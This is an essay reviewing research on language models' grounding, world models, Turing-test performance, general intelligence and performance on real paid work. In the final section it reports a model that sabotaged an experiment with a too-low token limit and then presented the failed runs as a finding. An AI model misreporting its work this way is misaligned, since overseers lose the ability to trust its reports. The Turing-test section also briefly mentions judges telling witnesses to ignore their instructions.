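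Han and colleagues studied versions of the models that had received further training after pretraining. In earlier work they cite, such training left a model's internal circuits largely intact, which suggests that much of this machinery developed as the models learned to predict text. If so, Riley's second step fails even for pretraining, because a network trained to predict language developed parts that do something else.

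The models resemble the brain less closely than the study's abstract suggests. Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic and code, assuming that people use the multiple demand network for all three. In the same year, Kean and colleagues, also working with Fedorenko, found that human deduction doesn't use that network. The models therefore seem to group some abilities that the brain keeps separate. Han and colleagues also note that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a scanner. They kept only tasks that the models could already do fairly well, so their results describe how successful reasoning is organised in a model and don't measure how far it extends.

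Other studies find less complete separation. Hanna and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for formal and functional tasks and found them only partly distinct. *On Emergent Social World Models* reports evidence that models connect theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker implies. The brain may do this too, since one human study suggests that people use the theory of mind network to understand implied meanings. For example, someone who hears "It's cold in here" may have to infer that the speaker wants the window closed.

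Developers can also build in the divisions deliberately. In 2026 AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a model whose blocks of weights specialised the way brain networks do. It reasoned as well as before and was easier to interpret and control.

Language models still differ greatly from the brain in how they handle long problems. Kean and colleagues' patients could find a rule with almost no language, whereas a language model usually writes its reasoning as a chain of thought. Lupyan and colleagues compare this to inner speech and point out that it improves performance on many tasks without new training material. It may help models in the same way that Baldo and colleagues think inner speech helps people, by keeping intermediate results available.

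Xie and Alanwar think developers should follow the brain more closely and use language only where a model communicates with people or other systems. They cite models that reason in images or internal numerical codes and outperform written chains of thought on several tasks. The drawback would be that people could no longer check a model's reasoning by reading it.

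## What can be learned from text alone

In pretraining, a language model gets words but not the things they refer to. Several philosophers and linguists have argued that such a learner can't pick up meaning, however much it reads. They usually cite Searle's Chinese room, Harnad's dictionary or Bender and Koller's octopus, often as if these were one argument. But only the octopus argument clearly implies that the learner will make mistakes, which matters if we judge machines by results.

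### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. The person follows the rules, which mention only the shapes of the symbols, and writes replies that seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the person runs this one perfectly without understanding any of the Chinese.

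In his Chinese room argument, Searle grants that the replies are perfect. So even if he is right about understanding, his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to do worse than a person at any task.

The usual reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker understands it even though no single neuron in their brain does. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, recalls making this reply in 2002. He had also argued that a room run by hand would be far too slow to teach us anything about computers. ChatGPT removed that objection, because computers run its calculations at the speed of conversation. By his count, the 2022 version has 175 billion weights, and a person who dealt with one weight a second would need about 5,500 years for each token.

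Brooks's earlier reasoning implies that ChatGPT understands Chinese, but he doesn't accept this because he thinks understanding requires contact with the physical world. He admits that these two positions are inconsistent. He had also expected that a program without such contact could never keep up a humanlike conversation, and he accepts that ChatGPT has challenged or broken that argument.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the best-known argument that meaning requires contact with the world. As Xie and Alanwar retell it, a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more words they can't read. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and concluded that some symbols must be grounded directly in sensory input. Unlike Searle's argument, Harnad's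 allows that the symbols in a machine with a camera could have meaning.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people. It has never seen life on land, but it becomes so good at predicting their messages that it could take the place of one of them. If it then had to pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, its skill with the word would not help. Bender and Koller used the example to argue that a learner with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they tied to the world and to what speakers intend. They also doubted that such a learner could imitate understanding, and expected it to fail when a situation calls for more than familiar patterns of words.

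Some early language models failed in this way. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a model had to decide which of two statements fitted an argument. A model called BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT's score fell almost to chance.

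In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

The octopus argument assumes that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this. The word "justice" is meaningful even though nobody can point to justice. Even for a physical object like a postage stamp, appearance hardly matters. A country could make its stamps from glass or sell them only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them to have a letter delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning is mostly its role, or how it relates to other concepts, as a stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery.

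Text contains a lot of evidence about such relations, because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity causes. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. In their view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before they knew its chemical composition. They don't claim that models have complete human concepts.

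The theory is also more demanding than it may seem. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), it traditionally requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. A model that only associates "stamp" with "letter" has little grasp of the concept of a stamp. It should also be able to conclude that a letter without a stamp may not arrive.

Colour is a good test because it seems so tied to the senses. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a model trained only on text recovers much of the geometry of colour, presumably including orange's place between red and yellow. Given a few examples that link words to actual colours, large models could match the rest of the structure to the real one. Likewise, the octopus might need to see only a few labelled objects to find the coconut.

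Another reply is that speakers can borrow reference from other people. Most of us have never knowingly seen the Andromeda galaxy, but we can talk about it because other people have, and we use their word for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may inherit reference similarly, since they learn from what people have written. This would settle what a model's words refer to, but the model could still be wrong about everything it says about Andromeda.

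### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind learn how things look largely from what others say. In studies that Xie and Alanwar review, blind people mostly agreed with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals. The two groups differed most on colour, but even there, blind people shared sighted people's understanding of why objects have the colours they do.

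This is good evidence that language can make up for a missing sense. It is weaker evidence about a learner with no senses at all, because a blind child who has stroked a cat can use that experience to imagine a tiger. But a model trained only on text has learned some of the same facts about appearance.

### Limits that can be proved

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, approached the dispute mathematically. They considered a learner that can find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Real text offers similar clues. Programmers write tests stating that two pieces of code should give equal results, and sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" also equate two things.

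If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always tell which expressions mean the same, without ever finding out what their values are. Given "2 + 6", it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order until it finds the first with the same value, then uses that expression's position in the list as a label. Any other expression equal to 8 gets the same label.

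This can become impossible when values depend on context. Suppose a family of programming languages differs only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner wants to know whether "n is less than M" is always true. It tries 10, 1,000 and a million, and the answer is yes each time, but M might be infinite or it might be a million and one. However many numbers the learner tries, a larger one could still give a different answer.

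Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but their proof does not cover it. Like Gold's theorem on grammar, their result counts anything less than perfect success in every possible case as failure. They note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. A person limited to the same questions would also fail to identify M if it had no upper limit.

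In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' probabilities show when one sentence follows logically from another. In theory they should, because speakers avoid saying what they have already implied. The probabilities did show this well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the one expected, because people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts.

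A more practical limit comes from Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. They ask how well anyone could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

M is the meaning, U the utterance and C the context, such as who is speaking and what they can see. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context, which is usually very little. The second term is the information about the meaning that only the context supplies, and a model can't recover it from the utterance, however much text it is trained on.

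Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, so "have chewing gum?" may mean "do you have chewing gum?" In about 905,000 short lines from television subtitles, speakers dropped the pronoun a fifth of the time. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that nobody could identify the right pronoun from the line alone in more than about 94 per cent of cases. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. Models with up to 14 billion weights did little better, including some that had also trained on images.

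A person who saw only the line would face the same limit. A model that reads the whole conversation can do better because it has some of the context. The result therefore doesn't establish a general limit on machines, but it does show that a model reading a transcript is at a disadvantage against someone who was in the room.

### Internal maps of the world

A model could predict text from a long list of word associations, or it could represent the situation that the text describes. The first well-known attempt to tell these apart used the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model never saw a board or the rules, and each move was one of 60 tokens. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. It hadn't simply memorised games, because the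 error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves was left out of the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong for 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for a probe of an untrained model. A probe can find information that the model itself never uses, so they also altered the activity to change a disc from white to black. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

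Some later models predicted well but seemed to have poor internal maps. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The best model made legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map that its routes implied, it looked like a tangle, and the model often made impossible turns when forced to take a detour.

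Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found something similar with a model that predicted planets' orbits accurately, even in solar systems absent from its training data. They gave the model a few examples of the gravitational forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law would have needed only a few examples, but the forces this one predicted followed a nonsensical law, which differed for each sample of solar systems. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), training on as many as 20 billion tokens did not produce Newton's law, and the reason remained unclear.

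The planet model is fair evidence that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good theory. But it learned only from coordinates, whereas a language model's training text includes many explanations of Newton's law. Text contains theories that people took centuries to find, so a model trained on it doesn't have to rediscover them.

A later study reached a different conclusion about the taxi model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map of Manhattan. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they changed the position represented inside the model, it usually chose the correct turn for the new intersection. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Without this signal, the model still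 made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

The model went wrong because it lost track of its position on the map. It stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on unusually long routes the signal for the current position grew so weak that the signal for another intersection could interfere with it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

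Other taxi models really did have poor maps, depending on the routes they had learned from:

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered | Forced detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with some variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The model in the first row was smaller than the other two, which were the same size. A driver who always takes the shortest route learns little about how the side streets connect. If the same is true of text, a model should represent a situation more accurately when people have described it in many different ways than when they always describe it the same way.

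Ordinary language models show some evidence of such maps. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports internal patterns that correspond to the positions of objects in space. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, had people and models read short stories in which characters carried objects from place to place, then say where one object had ended up. People's accuracy fell from 87 per cent for one object that stayed put to 65 per cent for three that moved. Two models with about 70 billion weights were almost always right, however complicated the story.

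The comparison somewhat favours the models, because people had at most 40 seconds to read each story, while a transformer can look back at every word. But word association can't easily explain the result, since the models Drożdż and Heilbron tested also did well when the objects had made-up names. A model with only 410 million weights matched the people when it had to choose between possible answers. The octopus, too, could presumably keep track of where the coconut was without knowing what one looked like.

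### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell, and he called this tacit knowledge. Examples include riding a bicycle, which Riley mentions, and recognising a face. Describing a face can even make it harder to recognise. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment that was repeated in 22 laboratories, in which people watched a video and, 20 minutes later, some of them described the face they had seen. Describing it lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points.

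Text can contain evidence of skills that its writers can't explain. Few native English speakers can state the rules they follow when they order adjectives, but they follow them when they write, so a model can learn the rules from their text. This gives machines that learn from examples an advantage over the hand-written programs of earlier decades, which needed somebody to put the knowledge into words first.

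Text is a much poorer source for skills that leave no trace in writing. A baker can feel when dough needs another minute of kneading, but even a million recipes don't record the pressure on her hands. The same goes for a nurse who senses that a patient looks wrong before any measurement has changed. This is the most serious remaining gap in what text can teach, and it affects judgement as well as movement. Because the gap is in the data, a machine might fill it by learning from cameras, microphones and sensors.

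Machines have already learned some physical skills from video. Xie and Alanwar describe V-JEPA 2, a system trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects without further training, and succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the object. A robot controller from another project, built on a model that generates video instead of the usual one trained on pictures and text, needed roughly a tenth as much data. Linking words to objects may take even less data. A model trained on 61 hours of video and sound from one child's head camera learned to match words to objects and could apply them to new examples.

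### When models have pictures but copy the text

Giving a model pictures doesn't ensure that it will use them. In September 2026 Xie and Alanwar tested this with a method from the study of human perception, in which two sources of information about the same thing disagree slightly. Someone who combines them sensibly gives more weight to the more reliable source. In the simplest version of the theory, where σ is the typical error of each source, the right weight for the image is:

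(1/σ<sub>image</sub>²) ÷ (1/σ<sub>image</sub>² + 1/σ<sub>text</sub>²)

If the image is typically off by 0.10 and the text by 0.05, the image should get a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2. People combine sight and touch in roughly this way.

Six models were given an image of a blurred marker on a ruled line and a sentence that gave a range for its position. If the sentence put the marker between 0.35 and 0.45 while the image showed it at 0.50, a model that ignored the image would answer 0.40, the middle of the range. Depending on the model, between 39 and 78 per cent of answers were exactly the middle of the range. All six gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted by only 11 to 82 per cent as much as they should have. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, came closest.

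The models relied more on the image when the text didn't supply an answer. When shown pictures such as a photograph of a banana recoloured purple, they named the colour in the image 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the chance of a correct answer by only 4 to 9 percentage points.

Models that process sound can have the same problem. In a test that Xie and Alanwar cite, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult" and the model has to judge the speaker's age from the voice. Across a range of such questions, 12 models gave the answer suggested by the words 64 per cent of the time.

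Robots can make the opposite mistake and ignore the words. Xie and Alanwar instructed simulated robots to do a different task from the usual one. In a scene where one controller had practised ten tasks, and so needed the instruction to select the right one, it followed the instruction 97 per cent of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had always matched a single task, it almost never did. It carried out the familiar task even when the instruction was gibberish. A second controller followed the instruction 28 per cent of the time in those scenes, so how developers train a controller also matters.

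Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a controller rely on its camera. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The controller could have learned to identify the task from the square, but it ignored the square and kept following the instructions, which already contained all the information it needed. Developers who want a model to learn from pictures what text leaves out may therefore have to train it on tasks it can't solve from the text alone.

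## Does fluent language show general intelligence?

René Descartes gave the classic argument that only a mind could hold a conversation. In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, he allowed that a machine might speak words, and even cry out in pain when touched in the right place. But he thought no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

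Descartes thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it did, and that nobody could fit in enough of them to deal with every situation in life, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that can be used in any situation. This led him to a second test, which gets much less attention. A machine might do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from understanding.

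In 1950, Alan Turing chose conversation as his test for machines because it can turn to almost any subject. In his game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is the person. His sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The sum was 34,957 plus 70,764, and the reply, given after about 30 seconds, was 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that added instantly and correctly would give itself away. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

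### Machines that pass for people

For decades, no program could reliably pass as human in conversation. Eliza (1966) used templates to imitate a psychotherapist, and Parry (1972) imitated a patient with schizophrenia. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for such programs, ended without awarding its grand prize. In 2023, players of an online game called Human or Not chatted briefly with an unseen partner, and recognised language models only 60 per cent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites a later experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of chats and GPT-4o in 77 per cent.

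These tests were easier for machines to pass than Turing's, because the judge met one partner at a time and had to compare it with an imagined person. When judges compared older language models directly with a real person, they identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen ran this harder version with newer models. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from a website for paid research volunteers. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. Jones and Bergen prompted all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and some to do so as a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In a third experiment, 205 more volunteers had 15 minutes per game. The table shows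 how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Volunteers, 5 min | Volunteers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |

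Judges who can't tell a machine from a person will pick the machine half the time, and by that standard all three models passed when they played the persona. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Without the persona it won 36 per cent of its games overall, which would still satisfy Turing's prediction, and even Eliza fell only seven percentage points short of that mark.

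Critics find the high scores suspicious. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which discusses the earlier experiments, objects that a perfect imitation of a person should never score above 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that a machine can fit that idea better than most real people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds.

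The judges seldom tested anyone's intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about feelings, opinions or humour in half, but tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned a witness's style or how smoothly the conversation went. Some thought Eliza was human because it was rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. A witness who didn't know something any AI should know was also usually the person.

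A machine that openly outthought people would therefore fail the test, so it has to hide much of what it knows. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. They still think passing takes real ability, because a model has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with, and tricks of style alone would not achieve that. But Descartes and Turing valued conversation for its breadth, and a five-minute conversation with an ordinary judge covers very little.

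### Why fluency is a good sign in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. People with large vocabularies, for instance, are usually better than average at completing patterns of shapes, a task that involves no words. Spearman attributed the pattern to a shared factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence.

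The correlation between two tests, *r*, shows how well one predicts the other:

expected score on test 2 = r × score on test 1

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning have a correlation of 0.5. Someone two standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary, ahead of about 98 per cent of people, will on average be one standard deviation above the mean in reasoning, ahead of about 84 per cent. A stranger who speaks well therefore probably reasons better than most people, although plenty of eloquent people reason badly.

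Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single ability might contribute to every test, or separate abilities might grow together because good health and schooling help them all. Both explanations rely on facts about people, who have similar brains and childhoods, so neither gives a reason to expect the same pattern in a machine. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics too, but a pocket calculator can do the same multiplication and can't prove a theorem.

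### Do abilities go together in language models?

Language models show a similar pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A single general factor accounted for much of the variation, and larger models scored higher on it. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), who studied 29 models on 27 tasks, thought three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the scores better than one.

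The research group Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That number would be a poor summary if models that were good at mathematics were no more likely than others to be good at programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 in October 2026, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

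A shared factor doesn't mean that any one model is equally good at everything, though. The usual statistical picture of a model's score on a test is:

score = a + b × g + e

Here *g* is the model's general ability and *b* is how much the test depends on it. The term *a* is how well models do on the test in general, and *e* is this model's particular strength or weakness on it. Imagine three models and a typical person taking two tests:

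| | Sums | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Typical person | 80 | 80 |

Across the three models, the correlation is perfect because a model's score on sums exactly predicts its score on puzzles. Yet Model C beats the person at sums and is very bad at puzzles. A correlation depends only on how far each model is from the average model on each test, not on *a*, so it can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

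The correlations may also exaggerate how well one skill predicts another among the best models. If a psychologist tested five-year-olds and adults together, vocabulary and arithmetic would correlate very strongly, because adults are better at both. The correlation among adults alone would be weaker. Samples that mix tiny language models with huge ones have the same problem. Among the best models, *g* varies little, so more of the difference between them comes from *e*.

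### The case that machines already have general intelligence

Even if fluency isn't enough to infer general ability, researchers can test many abilities directly. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) argued in *Nature* that such evidence now shows general intelligence in machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think it's enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

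Chen and colleagues point out that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from what they say and which problems they solve, and no single test is decisive. They ask for the same standard for machines. As Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the article, they sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
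- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They held that the best language models had reached the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few people ever reach. Models have since made progress on the third. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes, though solving problems that physicists had already posed may not count as a revolution.

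Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same claim earlier, comparing language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could run programs of any kind. On this view, a machine that can attempt nearly every mental task is general, even if it does most of them badly and can't outthink people.

The *Nature* article drew sharp replies from philosophers on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, would pass any typed test without being intelligent. No such table could exist, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> possible texts of just 100 tokens, and the visible universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. Like Searle's Chinese room, it concerns what intelligence is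 and has no bearing on how well a machine performs.

Maudlin's other argument is harder to answer. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but if she learns that many people have been making imitation fruit, it isn't prejudice to look more closely. Similarly, we can infer a lot from a person's good conversation because of what we know about people, and that knowledge doesn't apply to something engineers built to produce good conversation. The correlations support Maudlin here. Chen and colleagues can reply that they did look more closely, since their case also rests on olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems. That answers the worry about conversation, but leaves open how much an olympiad medal predicts about a machine's other abilities.

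Daniel Story accused Chen and colleagues of changing their definition, because they begin with the tasks that people can do but then call it "anthropocentric bias" to demand the ones that need a body. Chen and colleagues had argued that Stephen Hawking's intelligence was undiminished although he dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence requires movement, but it is weaker for tasks that combine judgement with perception, such as deciding by feel whether dough is ready.

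Will Conner thought a generally intelligent system should be able to form new goals when a situation calls for them. Chen and colleagues compare a language model to the Oracle at Delphi, which needed only to answer accurately when asked. An oracle meets their definition of general intelligence, but someone has to know what to ask it. It would be risky to hire an architect who produced perfect drawings on request but never mentioned that the site floods.

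They also compare a model's inventions, usually called hallucinations, to human false memories. A commenter named nikolasdi replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. If an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and flags the doubtful answers, a client knows which ones to check, but if the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time and equally confident throughout, the client has to check everything.

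### Uneven ability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell builds her case around this unpredictability. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she describes systems that do extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't. Descartes's second test was based on almost the same idea. Mitchell writes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, but that this isn't so for AI. This only seems to contradict the statistical studies, because they test whether a model that beats other models at one task will beat them at another, whereas she is asking whether a model that beats people at one task will beat them at a similar one.

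Her best-known example is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A model that subtracts those five gets 185. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail like this.

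Mitchell says benchmarks hide such weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A model may also give the right answer for the wrong reason. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. Exams such as the bar exam are also based on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books.

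The best evidence against her view comes from unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in new environments and measures how efficiently the player works out what to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, considers this effectively equal to human performance. The result is strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat their training, at least for short, self-contained puzzles with a definite solution.

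People's abilities are uneven too. A law professor may struggle to add up a restaurant bill, and everyone is worse at long division than a calculator. We don't usually notice because we measure machines against the human pattern of strengths and treat that pattern as even. An uneven machine could therefore outthink people at many tasks. But society has long arranged work around human weaknesses and has only begun to do so for those of machines. Some observers already combine the ideas of general and uneven intelligence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

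### Is it a mistake to compare them?

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger (2026) argue that human intelligence belongs mainly to groups. Scientists, for example, depend on shared methods, on each other's criticism and on a language that took thousands of years to develop. On this view, a machine that beats one person in an exam has not beaten human intelligence. They also note that about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so models learn from a narrow part of what people know.

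Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are right that the opponent matters, which is why Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against large groups of experts. This calls for a harder comparison, but it doesn't show that comparing machines with people is a "category error". They compare performance themselves when they cite evidence that groups can outperform their most capable members. If we can compare a team's results with one person's, we can also compare a machine's results with either.

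Their claim that AI systems work in isolation was already becoming outdated, since developers now run large teams of agents that divide up a problem. They could fairly answer that these agents still start from knowledge built up by human societies, and that people set the agents' problems and check much of their work. The machines deserve less credit for that reason, but their results are just as good.

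### Evidence from paid work

Mitchell also objects that benchmarks test tasks, whereas a job requires seeing how tasks fit together and adapting when something changes. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing a job. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the index's 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One project requires a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a bathroom, based on site photographs and measurements. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

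When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached about 16 per cent. Some of that gain came from better software around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects.

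A score of 41 per cent means that the machine's work was worse than the professional's in most cases. Another freelancer would also score below 100 per cent, because their work would sometimes fall short of the first professional's and hardly any freelancer could attempt both the architecture and the audio. Compared with any one person, a machine that can do two-fifths of such a varied list is already remarkably broad. But a client can hire a different specialist for each project, and is still better off doing so for most of them.

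In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried something similar with Epoch AI's own work. They gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, then marked the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

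Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. In the formula for test scores, they have about the same *g*, and the 17-point gap comes from *e*. Anyone choosing between them by the index alone would have missed this gap.

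An average of 82 per cent with no task up to standard may look contradictory, but small gaps add up when every requirement matters. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of meeting them all is *p*<sup>10</sup>:

0.65<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1%

0.82<sup>10</sup> ≈ 14%

0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 90%

A model that is weak in one area out of ten can therefore score well on average and still need a person to check everything it does. For the same reason, a modest further improvement could make its work on many tasks acceptable within a short time. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

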